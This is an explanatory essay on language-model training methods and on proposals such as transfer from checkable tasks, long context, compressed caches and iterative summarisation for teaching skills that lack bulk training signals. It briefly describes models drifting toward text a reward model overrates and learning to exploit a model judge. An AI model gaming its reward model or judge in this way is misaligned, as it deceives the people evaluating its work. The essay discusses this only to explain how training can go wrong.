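# Longer context, tools, deployment feedback, self-distillation and continual learning: can they teach AI what scalable supervision cannot?

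## How models are trained now and where the supervision runs out

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants built on such models. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed once the model is in use. During training, the weights are repeatedly adjusted slightly to improve a score. The score can be based on the next word of a real document, an example answer, a rating, or the result from a program that runs the model's code. Scalable supervision means training signals like these, which developers can produce in very large amounts without a matching amount of human judgement.

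Much of what people learn at work comes with no such signal. A barrister finds out after two years whether a line of argument held up, and never finds out whether another would have done better. A new employee learns which of the firm's databases nobody trusts. Skills like these make up the supervision gap. No bulk signal exists for them, so current training teaches them poorly, or only by transfer from other skills. Researchers have proposed several ways to teach them, including longer inputs, tools and written memory, learning from real use, and training a model to do without help what it can already do with help. Each proposal adds to the existing training recipe or tries to get around one of its limits, so this section describes that recipe first.

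### Predicting text and imitating answers

Pretraining takes most of the computing. The model reads a document and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token; the document itself holds the right answer. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make this sum as large as possible on average over the whole collection of text:

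$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. A page of a thousand tokens yields about a thousand small corrections, and nobody has to label anything because the text itself supplies each correct next token. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports training two models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a smaller model family. Pretraining took about 47 of the 56 days spent on its 32-billion-parameter model, and all later stages took nine.

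Where text is scarce, developers generate more of it. NVIDIA generated about 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), mainly from English documents. For the twelve main languages, one model translated each document and scored the result from 0 to 100, and NVIDIA kept translations that scored 75 or above. NVIDIA conceded that a model judging its own translations may favour them. This method produces more text from existing documents but doesn't add facts that those documents lacked.

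A freshly pretrained model may continue a question with five more questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer by imitating examples. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and apply the same next-token objective, counting only the tokens of the response. These examples cost more than web pages because someone competent has to produce them. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says each skill requires hundreds of experts or more, who write sample answers and grading guides for an industry that earns billions of dollars a year. Models now write many of the examples too, which lowers the cost wherever an existing model can already do the task. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, for instance, includes synthetic answers with long passages of reasoning.

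### Learning from ratings

Many requests have no single right answer, but people can usually pick the better of two responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those choices to train models. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the fine-tuned model writes several responses to a prompt, people rank them, and developers train a separate reward model to predict the ranking. The main model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This scales because the reward model, once trained on a limited number of human comparisons, can score any number of new responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that workers on data platforms select the responses they prefer and also probe the model for failures. DeepSeek-AI's V4 models grade answers against written rubrics, which the company says requires only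 a minimal set of human annotations.

Practice against a learned score can go wrong, because the model may drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers usually subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. If the model in training answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1, while the reference copy gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. It is zero if the two agree exactly. The penalty keeps the model in training close to the reference copy unless moving away raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty.

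RLHF is also on-policy, meaning that the model trains on its own attempts rather than on text written by others. On-policy training corrects the mistakes a model actually makes, including those that follow from going wrong partway through an answer. DeepSeek-AI combined on-policy training with distillation in the last stage of V4. It first trained more than ten specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding. A single student model then wrote its own attempts, and training reduced the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and those of the relevant specialist.

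### Checkable, and repeatable

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) became a major stage of training in 2025. The model makes one complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, and a program replaces the judge by running tests or comparing the final number with the known answer. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to show the model a solution, and a single checker can grade any number of attempts. In some fields, a program can also write the tasks. *TRON* (2026), a collection for training models to reason about images, consists of 520 programs that each generate problems at graded levels of difficulty and provide a way to check the answers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) was trained in environments for terminal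 use, office work, software engineering, search, mathematics and more, with 16 rollouts per sample.

If every attempt in a group fails, none is above average and the model doesn't change. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book, compares reinforcement learning to a sculptor and says that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". How much more attempts help depends on how often the model succeeds. If it solves a task with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. At one success in a hundred, 16 rollouts include a success about 15% of the time, and a thousand rollouts almost always do. At one in a thousand, the figures fall to 1.6% and 63%.

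Even a successful attempt provides little information, because a pass-or-fail verdict conveys at most one bit, however long the attempt. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a million tokens as a reasonable guess for the length of an attempt at the hardest tasks. That works out to less than one bit per million tokens generated, whereas pretraining has a target at every token. Developers compensate by training on many attempts.

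So a program must be able to check the result, and the model must be able to repeat the attempt many times from the same starting point. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel calls domains that allow this repetition "grindable" and says a domain must be both grindable and verifiable. He mentions hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task. Published recipes use fewer at a time, 8 in TRON and 16 in Nemotron 3 Ultra, though the same or a similar problem can appear again.

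Fixing a software repository suits the method almost perfectly. Developers remove a feature, copy the repository into a thousand identical containers, run an agent in each, and then run the tests. Slowness is still a problem, though. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA gave software engineering its own training stage because its long rollouts held up the shorter tasks.

Buying something from a website is just as easy to check, since the order either goes through or doesn't. But a thousand agents can't practice the same checkout on Amazon, which would detect and block them. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why computer use lagged behind coding, though he allows for others, such as a shortage of visual training data. He also expected the lag to shrink once AI could build faithful copies of common applications. In July 2026, Anthropic listed computer use among the largest gains of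 Claude Opus 5, so the lag does not look permanent.

A court case ends in a result that a program could record, but the result comes only once, after months or years, from one judge who heard one version of the argument. The lawyers make hundreds of decisions along the way, and nobody can rerun the case with one of them changed to see whether the judgment changes. A business is even harder to rerun, because its customers and competitors change while it operates, and a second attempt would begin in a different market. A language model could act as the judge in a simulated trial, but training would then teach whatever persuades that model, which may or may not be what persuades real judges.

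### Four kinds of gap

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that pretraining already covers all this, despite how much people have written about law and business. He argues that for most tasks the written record contains descriptions, commentary and advice, but not the steps people took to do the work. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. The missing signal results from four different shortages, and a single job can have all of them.

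Supervision runs short when outcomes are slow or one-off, as with court cases, companies and long scientific experiments. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (Interconnects, 2025), Nathan Lambert estimated that a typical training attempt used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and that the attempts people hoped to train on next would use 1 million to 100 million. He leaned towards pessimism about tasks whose feedback takes hours or days. He noted that the harder the problem, the less training can rely on parallel runs or repeated tries, which had made reinforcement learning work.

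Some knowledge is local to one workplace, such as who has to approve a change, which customer always pays late, and what broke the last time someone touched the billing system. An intern learns these things in weeks, but they never reach a training set. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), a thousand people in a common occupation could supply some 300 years of experience by recording their screens for four months, but to learn a skill specific to one role, the AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job. Many firms also guard such data as their advantage over competitors, and AI suppliers win their business by promising never to train on it.

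*Quality that is hard to judge.* A strategy memo or a choice of research direction can look excellent and be wrong. Ratings do exist in bulk for such work, but they measure what raters like on reading it. The trouble reaches even into coding: Reed cites a finding that the maintainers of real projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test of software repair. Rubrics help, up to the point where quality depends on something nobody thought to write down. (Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models more capable than their supervisors, is a different question; here a competent human may struggle too, or may simply cost too much to ask each time.)

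Some ideas are rare in the training data or absent from it. Today's models can work with the transformer, the standard design of language models, because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A technique invented last month may have only a paper or two. Forethought argues that adding those papers to the next training run would help much less than one might expect, because models need training data that covers an idea in many different contexts. AI systems could write that data themselves, at some expense. Reed goes further, arguing that some information doesn't exist yet. For example, there is no information about how buyers respond to a new product until someone offers it to them.

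Researchers disagree about how far skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to these four areas. If the skills transfer well enough, much of the gap closes without any new training signal.

### Where a model can keep what it learns

A model can get better at a task by using material in its context window, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. The context window is the text and other input that the model can take into account at once, and in the newest systems it holds a million tokens, the length of several long novels. For example, a model given a firm's style guide and three corrected letters will write a better fourth letter within seconds.

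Longer contexts take more memory because the model stores internal results for all the text so far, in what is called a KV cache, to avoid reprocessing that text for each new token. Patel gives the example of Llama 3 70B, an older open model whose cache grows by 320 kilobytes with every token. At that rate, a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights. Newer designs need far less memory. With a million tokens in context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs a tenth of the cache of DeepSeek's previous model. In most systems, though, whatever the model worked out during one conversation is unavailable in the next unless something has saved it.

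Changing a model's weights makes learning last without taking up room in the context window. A long-known risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new destroys abilities it already had. NVIDIA saw a mild case in 2026. After it trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on software engineering with inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, the model scored 33.5 on a test with million-token inputs. Training on a further 9 billion tokens raised the score to 81.0. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen points out that multi-stage training would fail if large models forgot as badly as the small networks in earlier research, because each stage uses very different material from the last. He thinks scale and pretraining have reduced the problem considerably but not eliminated it.

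Patel uses "continual learning" to mean updating a model's weights from experience in deployment. Lampinen uses it for any way a system keeps improving throughout its existence, and he includes written notes, retrieved documents and compressed caches among the candidate methods. An assistant that writes its corrections in a file and reads the file each morning is a continual learner by Lampinen's definition but not by Patel's. A claim that a system learns continually is therefore hard to assess without knowing whether its weights change.

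Suppose a bookkeeper tells an assistant that it has filed a supplier's invoices under the wrong code. Three questions show how any proposed route would handle the correction.

1. Where does the new information come from? In this case it came from a person who knew the firm's accounts. A model that sets itself ten thousand practice invoices may become quicker and steadier, but it won't discover the right code for this supplier unless something from the firm gets in.
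2. Where is it kept? It could sit in the context window until the session ends, in a file, in a small set of added weights for this one firm, or in the main weights that every customer shares. The choice settles how long the correction lasts, who else benefits and what it might damage.
3. Does later performance on new tasks improve because of it? Filing the same invoice correctly next week shows only that the system stored the answer. A better test is a different supplier with a similar arrangement, and it needs a comparison with the same assistant that never received the correction, which might have got the new case right anyway.

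## The case that more training on checkable tasks will be enough

The simplest response to the supervision gap is to train models on more tasks that a program can check, without trying to close the gap directly. The argument is that a model that practises on enough varied tasks of this kind will learn general work habits, such as planning, noticing mistakes, trying another approach and learning unfamiliar systems quickly, and will then use them on tasks that nobody can check. The other routes are needed only to the extent that this training falls short.

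In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes training on millions of verifiable tasks, spread over thousands of environments, as the AI labs' main research bet. An environment is a small practice world with starting files or data, tools the model may use, a task, and a way to score the result. Patel doubts the bet. He estimates that models learn from examples during training about a millionth as efficiently as humans do. The labs reply that training is a one-time cost. If a lab spent a billion dollars teaching a model to debug software and customers then ran ten billion sessions, the teaching would cost ten cents a session. How quickly the model learns within a session matters more to the customer, and Patel accepts that this has improved as reinforcement learning has grown.

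The cost of training a model on specialised knowledge, such as one firm's billing system, can't be spread over billions of uses. On this view, that training is unnecessary, because a model that learns fast enough can read about the system when it starts work there, given a long enough context. The argument therefore depends on whether training on checkable tasks teaches models to learn fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a 2026 model, gives some evidence that it does, reporting a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. But the games have definite goals and allow restarts without penalty, and most workplaces offer neither.

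In a 2025 Interconnects post, Lambert made an observation that also helps the optimists, although he meant it as a caution. He inferred from OpenAI's description of Deep Research, an agent that uses millions of tokens on a single query, that developers were training agents on the pieces of a long job, then getting the long behaviour by prompting the model and letting it run. If training on the pieces is enough, developers may never need a reward for the whole job.

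### Making more work checkable

The bet gets easier to win if more work counts as checkable. One method uses rubrics, lists of criteria that a good answer should meet, each with a weight. In the scheme of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model judge decides whether the response $\hat y$ to a prompt $x$ meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

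$c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose the rubric for a memo gives weight 3 to naming the main risk, 2 to recommending one option and 1 to staying under a page. A memo that names the risk and stays under a page but recommends nothing earns 4/6, or about 0.67. With a single criterion, "matches the known answer", the formula reduces to ordinary RLVR.

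*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes one experiment in which verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open questions worked better together than either did alone. Rubrics also help in mathematics, where they can penalise a bad step that happens to lead to the right answer. Writing criteria for every question takes work, so one system in the survey, QuRL, extracts them from web pages.

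*RLPR* (2025) trains a model without a judge. The model reasons about a question, and the reward is the probability the model then assigns to the words of a reference answer. This works for answers too freely worded for exact matching, but someone still has to supply the reference answer. Rubrics still leave out any criterion that nobody thought to write down, and a model can learn to exploit a model judge just as it can exploit the reward model in RLHF.

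Environments were long a bottleneck because engineers built them by hand, but models now build them too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes one method in detail. An agent receives a category of task, such as planning a trip. It collects data on hotels, restaurants and sights from the internet, stores the data in a database and writes search tools. It then writes an easy task, a program that solves it using only those tools, and a program that checks the solution. It revises the programs until the solution passes the check, then makes the task harder and repeats. DeepSeek-AI kept only tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts, since a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. That left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks.

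One of the tasks asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or sight, with a limit on meal costs that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding such a plan requires searching many combinations, but checking one is quick. DeepSeek-AI chose tasks that are "hard to solve but easy to verify", so the recipe produces more checkable work but doesn't assess whether the traveller would enjoy the trip.

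Other work has increased the number of environments or widened the range of subjects. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents a pipeline that generated 1,000 environments, each with a database that records the agent's changes. The pipeline in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) starts from an invented person, works out how someone with that background would do a job, and invents the tools. It adds prohibitions, such as no rebooting during a database repair, and grades the attempt with a rubric. For computer use, the environment can be a cloned shop or email program.

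### What carries over

Training on more environments improves a model's results in environments it has never seen. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presents 400 hand-built environments, which are programs that generate problems such as sorting lists, solving Sudokus and finding integrals. Each program raises the difficulty once the model gets 90% of the hardest current problems right. Scores on 50 held-out environments kept rising as the number of training environments grew from 1 to 4, 16 and 256. Training on all 400 raised a small model's average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points after its earlier reinforcement learning had levelled off. Continuing the earlier training instead added 0.49 points and used more than three times as much compute.

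The variety of training tasks seems to matter more than their number. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments did better on mathematics, which was outside its training, than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports gains on unseen tool-use tasks as the number of environments grew from 50 to 75 and then to 85. It interprets the smaller second gain as a sign of diminishing returns, but this is weak evidence because the second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first.

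Training on a narrow set of tasks can fail to improve performance on other tasks, or even lower it. When DeepSeek-AI applied reinforcement learning only to its synthetic environments, the model improved on tool-use tests it had not been trained on. When it used only code and search tasks, those scores did not improve. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compares agents trained in separate worlds, including household chores, online shopping and box-pushing puzzles. Training raised success in the agent's own world and often lowered it in the others. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) offers a reason. People use "environment scaling" to mean adding more attempts, more tasks under the same rules, or new worlds with different rules. An agent that has done ten thousand tasks in one simulated shop may have learned only that shop's rules.

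Nearly all these tests have a checker, so they show transfer from one checkable task to another. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those strong in mathematics had not carried the gains to other areas. They then trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning raised its average on four tests of conversation, instruction-following, common sense and factual reliability from 45.7 to 53.2, while imitating worked solutions from a larger model lowered it to 21.1 or 29.0, depending on the style of solution. But well over half of the gain from reinforcement learning came from a single test, on which the base model had scored 10, and instruction-following barely improved, from 69.2 to 70.0. These four tests also have answer keys, even though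 their subject isn't mathematics.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative comparison in *Where and What to Reward?*. In each run they trained Qwen3-4B with the same algorithm and number of prompts, and varied only which prompts they used and where the reward came from. They tested open-ended conversation with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares a system's answers with those of a reference model. The scores below are percentages. General-Reasoner is a model that other researchers had trained on a much larger number of checkable questions.

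| Training given to Qwen3-4B | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Imitating 5,000 conversations | 46.2 | 2.6 | 12.6 |
| RLVR on 5,000 mathematics problems | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| RLVR on 5,000 questions from many subjects | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| General-Reasoner, 230,000 such questions | 77.0 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| Reward model on 5,000 chat prompts | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

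Mathematics practice alone produced about 70% of the Arena-Hard gain that direct training on conversation produced, and about 45% of the AlpacaEval gain, which is encouraging for optimists. But the amount of checkable training made almost no difference. General-Reasoner had 46 times as many questions as the models with 5,000 and did no better at conversation. Its training recipe differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, but the result doesn't fit well with the view that more checkable training will be enough.

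The reverse transfer is also a problem for the bet. Training on chat prompts with a reward model that was given no correct answers improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did. One explanation is that both kinds of training mostly draw out abilities the model already had from pretraining. If so, the gains in conversation are poor evidence that training on checkable tasks teaches a new general skill. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter model and with a second judge, but they tested only single replies, and the results could differ for jobs that last for days.

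### Computer use, a year on

Patel says computer use lags because agents can't cheaply repeat a purchase on a live website, which implies that progress should speed up once they can practise on copies of such sites. His description of slow progress is now out of date. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of 369 tasks on a real desktop system, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026 and the best agent system at 90.2%, compared with a human baseline of 72.4% according to gentic.news.

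Longer jobs are still difficult. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 of them, such as submitting an expenses claim or filling in a visa form, and they take people a median of 1.6 hours. Where it can, the benchmark site Steel.dev lists both the share of checkpoints a system reached and the share of tasks it completed in full. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 54.8% of checkpoints and completed 20.6% of tasks in a run by the benchmark's creators. Its successor, Opus 5, reached 68.3% and completed 31.4% in a run by Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark. On the tasks it didn't finish, Opus 5 still reached about half the checkpoints. Anthropic reports 77.9% and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but on modified tasks with modified grading. Systems are also getting faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored lower.

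Patel's explanation has held up better than his description. OSWorld 2.0 runs on virtual machines and self-hosted websites, which anyone can copy and reset, so the fast progress has come where tasks are easy to repeat. That fits his account without proving it, because the models' vision and general ability improved over the same period. Testing the same agents on live sites that nobody had cloned would help separate these explanations. If they did equally well there, practice on copies would be teaching skills that carry over to other sites.

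### Uneven results in real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of agents inside the company, is a useful test because research includes both well-defined subtasks and judgements that no program can grade. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between March and October the agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

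Agents' results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate at checking on training runs, but a 75% failure rate on complex coding for inference, the running of finished models. The agents did badly on inference code even though developers can run, test and time it, so the split doesn't match the one between checkable and uncheckable work. A checker makes training possible, but a task can still be too hard or too different from the practice tasks.

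Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement, a skill with no obvious checker. When they sampled ideas from the work on GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped to produce key insights about pretraining, and one researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. These accounts hint at improvement, but they are a handful of recollections and can't show whether it came from training on checkable tasks or from something else.

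### Strong but narrow

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the future of AI, accepts that RLVR is powerful but argues that it is narrow. In his account, pretraining gives a model shallow ability at nearly everything, while RLVR can raise its ability above any human's, but only in the skills to which developers apply it. He pointed to gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad from a model no larger than DeepSeek-V3. Later scores also fit his claim that RLVR is powerful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems.

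Nesov thinks the missing piece is general reinforcement learning, a method that would bring the depth of RLVR to everything pretraining covers, without an environment for each skill. One candidate is to have a model reason before it predicts the next word of an ordinary document and reward it for predicting well. Nesov likes the generality of this objective, which would let any text supply checkable tasks, but expects it to need too much computing until around 2029 to 2031. A critic argues that spending the same computing on a larger model would predict text better, because ordinary training improves prediction directly, while reinforcement learning has to find useful chains of reasoning by trial and error.

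Nesov and the labs may disagree less than they seem to. He concedes that models which create their own RLVR tasks during training could become superhuman at many things, even though the learning method would be no more general than before. A thousand narrow skills might cover most of an office job, but not the parts that nobody can simulate faithfully, such as a court case or a new business. For those, the labs still need skills to transfer from the tasks used in training.

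An experiment could test directly whether training on checkable tasks improves work that has no checker. Researchers would choose some of that work, say legal strategy or proposals for new research, and keep it out of all training after pretraining, along with any ratings or rubrics for it. They would then train one copy of a large model on a hundred checkable environments, another on a thousand and a third on ten thousand. Experts would grade the copies' work without knowing which copy had produced it, and where possible the researchers would also wait for the real outcomes. If the labs are right, the grades will rise steadily with the number of environments.

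## The case for longer context

New employees often take six months or more to become worth their salary, because they first have to learn how the place works. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes a proposal to give a model the same experience by fitting those six months into its context window, though he doubts that this is enough. The model would have every instruction, mistake and correction in its context whenever it worked, and its weights would not change on the job. Training on checkable tasks would teach it to learn quickly from what it reads, so that it could learn the job from the long context.

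One corrected invoice in the context window can change how a model files the next one, whereas training the same change into its weights usually takes many examples. A model whose weights stay fixed can't lose old skills. Each firm's experience stays in that firm's context, so an error there does no harm to other customers. Learning from context also gets around the lack of bulk training signals, because the model can read about a colleague's complaint or a lost sale without anyone having to turn it into a score.

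### How many tokens a job takes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, worked out how much context a job would fill. It assumed a screen recording with two images a second and 250 tokens per image, or 500 tokens a second. At that rate, 1 million tokens hold about 33 minutes of recording, 10 million hold between five and six hours, and 10 billion hold nearly eight months.

The eight-month estimate is for recording day and night. Someone who works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need almost three years to fill 10 billion tokens. Six months of their working hours would come to about 1.8 billion.

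Text takes up far less room. Epoch AI assumed that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech (125 words a minute), which adds about 60,000 tokens. It rounded the total up to 100,000 a day, or roughly 35 million a year. Most of that is private thought, which no employer can record. An AI agent would write down much of its reasoning as it worked, so the estimate fits an agent learning from its own work better than one learning by watching a person.

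A working year would therefore need between 35 and 3,600 times the million tokens that most leading models accept. Epoch AI noted that context windows had been growing 30-fold a year and thought that even a fraction of that pace would bring large changes soon. The windows of commercially available models have not kept growing that fast. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was released in 2025 and which Epoch AI used as its example of a modern model, already accepted a million tokens.

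### Where the cost comes from

Language models relate words to one another through a mechanism called attention. For each token, every layer of the model computes three lists of numbers: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query represents what the token needs from earlier text, the key represents what it offers to later tokens, and the value is the content it passes on. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, give the standard formula for the output at position $i$:

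$$y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{i}\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{t=1}^{i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_t/\sqrt d)}\;v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of each list. The fraction is large when the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$. The fractions add up to 1, so the output is an average of the values so far, weighted toward the best matches.

Attention compares each token with itself and every token before it, so reading $n$ tokens takes $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons, and a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. According to *HieraSparse* (2026), attention can take up half the time a model spends reading a 64,000-token input and 80% at 192,000 tokens.

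The KV cache holds these keys and values. Patel's older example, Llama 3 70B, has 80 layers, and for each token, every layer stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each, at two bytes per number. That comes to 320 KB per token, or 320 GB per million tokens. At that rate, a year of work as text would take 11 terabytes, and 10 billion tokens would take 3.2 petabytes.

A large cache also limits how many people one machine can serve. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran a smaller Llama model on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, and found that its peak output fell 77-fold when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

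### Why a bigger cache doesn't mean more learning

Patel also uses Llama 3 70B to compare context with pretraining. The model has 70 billion 16-bit weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 0.075 bits of weights per training token. Each token in context adds 320 KB to the cache, about 2.6 million bits. By this calculation, the model stores 35 million times as much information per token in context as it does per token in pretraining.

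Both figures measure storage space, so they don't show that a model learns 35 million times as much from a token in context. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits. The model computes the cache from those tokens using fixed weights, so the cache can't contain more information about the text than the text itself does. A million tokens of random digits would take up as much cache as a million tokens of a firm's correspondence.

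The ratio also depends on the model's design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion weights in its main network, trained on 45 trillion tokens, whose main cache takes 890 bytes per token. If its weights also count as 16 bits each, Patel's ratio drops to about 36,000, a thousandth of the Llama figure. Yet the model performs better overall than its predecessor, whose cache was four times as large. To measure learning, researchers would have to compare a model's performance on new tasks with and without the material in its context.

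### Reading and storing less

Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons. *ANOR* (2026) describes the usual method:

1. The model stores keys and values for the whole text, grouped into entries of one or more tokens, along with a compact description of each entry.
2. For each new token, a small component called an indexer uses the descriptions to estimate which entries matter most.
3. The model applies full attention to those entries and skips the rest.

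With a budget of 2,000 tokens, for example, a model with a million tokens in context would read 0.2% of them at each step. But it would still have to store all of them, because it may need a different part of the text for the next token.

Deleting or merging entries saves memory, but, as *UNIQUE* (2026) points out, the model can't get the original information back. That is a serious risk in a job, where a remark about a supplier in January may not matter until an invoice arrives in June.

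DeepSeek's recent models compress the text and then read it selectively. Some layers of *DeepSeek-V4* merge each run of neighbouring tokens into one entry, use an indexer to pick the most relevant entries, and keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. Other layers compress much more heavily and read all the compressed entries. With a million tokens in context, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computing per new token as DeepSeek's previous model.

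*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* goes further by sharing one set of keys and values across several layers and storing the numbers in four bits. Its main cache needs less than a gigabyte for a million tokens, and each new token takes only a quarter more computing at a million tokens than at 4,000. A year of text would need about 31 GB, enough to fit on one data-centre GPU. Memory alone therefore no longer rules out a year-long text context, although DeepSeek supports only a million tokens. Ten billion tokens of screen recording would still need 8.9 terabytes.

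### Training a small cache

Much of what people know about their jobs is hard to put into words, and a text summary of past work would lose it. Epoch AI takes this objection seriously and suggests that a learned KV cache might hold such knowledge better. Eyuboglu and colleagues had already built such caches, which they call cartridges.

A cartridge starts as a small set of keys and values, far fewer than the text would normally need. The system splits the text into chunks, and the model writes practice conversations about each one, using prompts that encourage different kinds of question. During training, one copy of the model has the chunk in its context, while another has only the cartridge. Training adjusts the cartridge's keys and values, but not the model's weights, to reduce the KL divergence between the two copies' next-token predictions.

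The practice conversations were essential. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cartridge only to predict the text, it reproduced the text perfectly with 107 times less memory but made the model worse at answering other questions. Cartridges trained on conversations matched ordinary reading on long-document tests with 38.6 times less memory, and one GPU could produce 26.4 times as much output. Other methods lost quality quickly when they compressed the cache more than twofold. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), which extends the method to large document collections, reports that compression is usually 10 to 100 times.

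In one test, a Llama model with a 128,000-token context window had to translate from Kalamang, a language with very few written materials, using a 484,000-token textbook. With a cartridge made from the whole book, the model scored 11 points higher on a translation metric than when it read the first 130,000 tokens, and about as well as when it read a hand-picked selection.

This suits a manual that thousands of people will consult. It suits a changing workplace less well, because each new batch of experience needs more training. The researchers did find, though, that a model can use several cartridges together without retraining. A cartridge is also trained to imitate a model that has the text in front of it, so it will copy that model's failure to draw the right lesson.

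### Summarising and continuing

People who work on a hard problem for days don't usually reread every page of their rough work. They note where they have got to and carry on from there. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, trained a model to do something similar, using a method called RC:

1. The model reasons about a problem for up to 16,000 tokens.
2. It writes a summary of one or two paragraphs covering what it tried and concluded.
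3. The system throws away the reasoning and keeps the summary.
4. The model returns to the problem with the summary, and may check the earlier answer, refine it or try another approach.

Twelve rounds allow 192,000 tokens of reasoning, but no round is longer than those the model trained on. For training, the researchers ran three rounds, picked two of the summaries, and had the model make eight attempts from each, rewarding those that reached the right answer. They also saved summaries as starting points for later training, so the model could learn from late rounds without regenerating the early ones.

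A small model with 4 billion weights scored 39.8% on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, when it reasoned for 16,000 tokens in one go. RC raised that to 56.7% without extra training and to 66.3% with training. At 512,000 tokens, 32 times the length used in training, the trained model scored nearly 70%. Wu and colleagues also collected problems that the original model had failed 256 times in a row. Given 16 tries and long reasoning, the trained model solved nearly 35% of them, compared with 20% for the original model using the same procedure.

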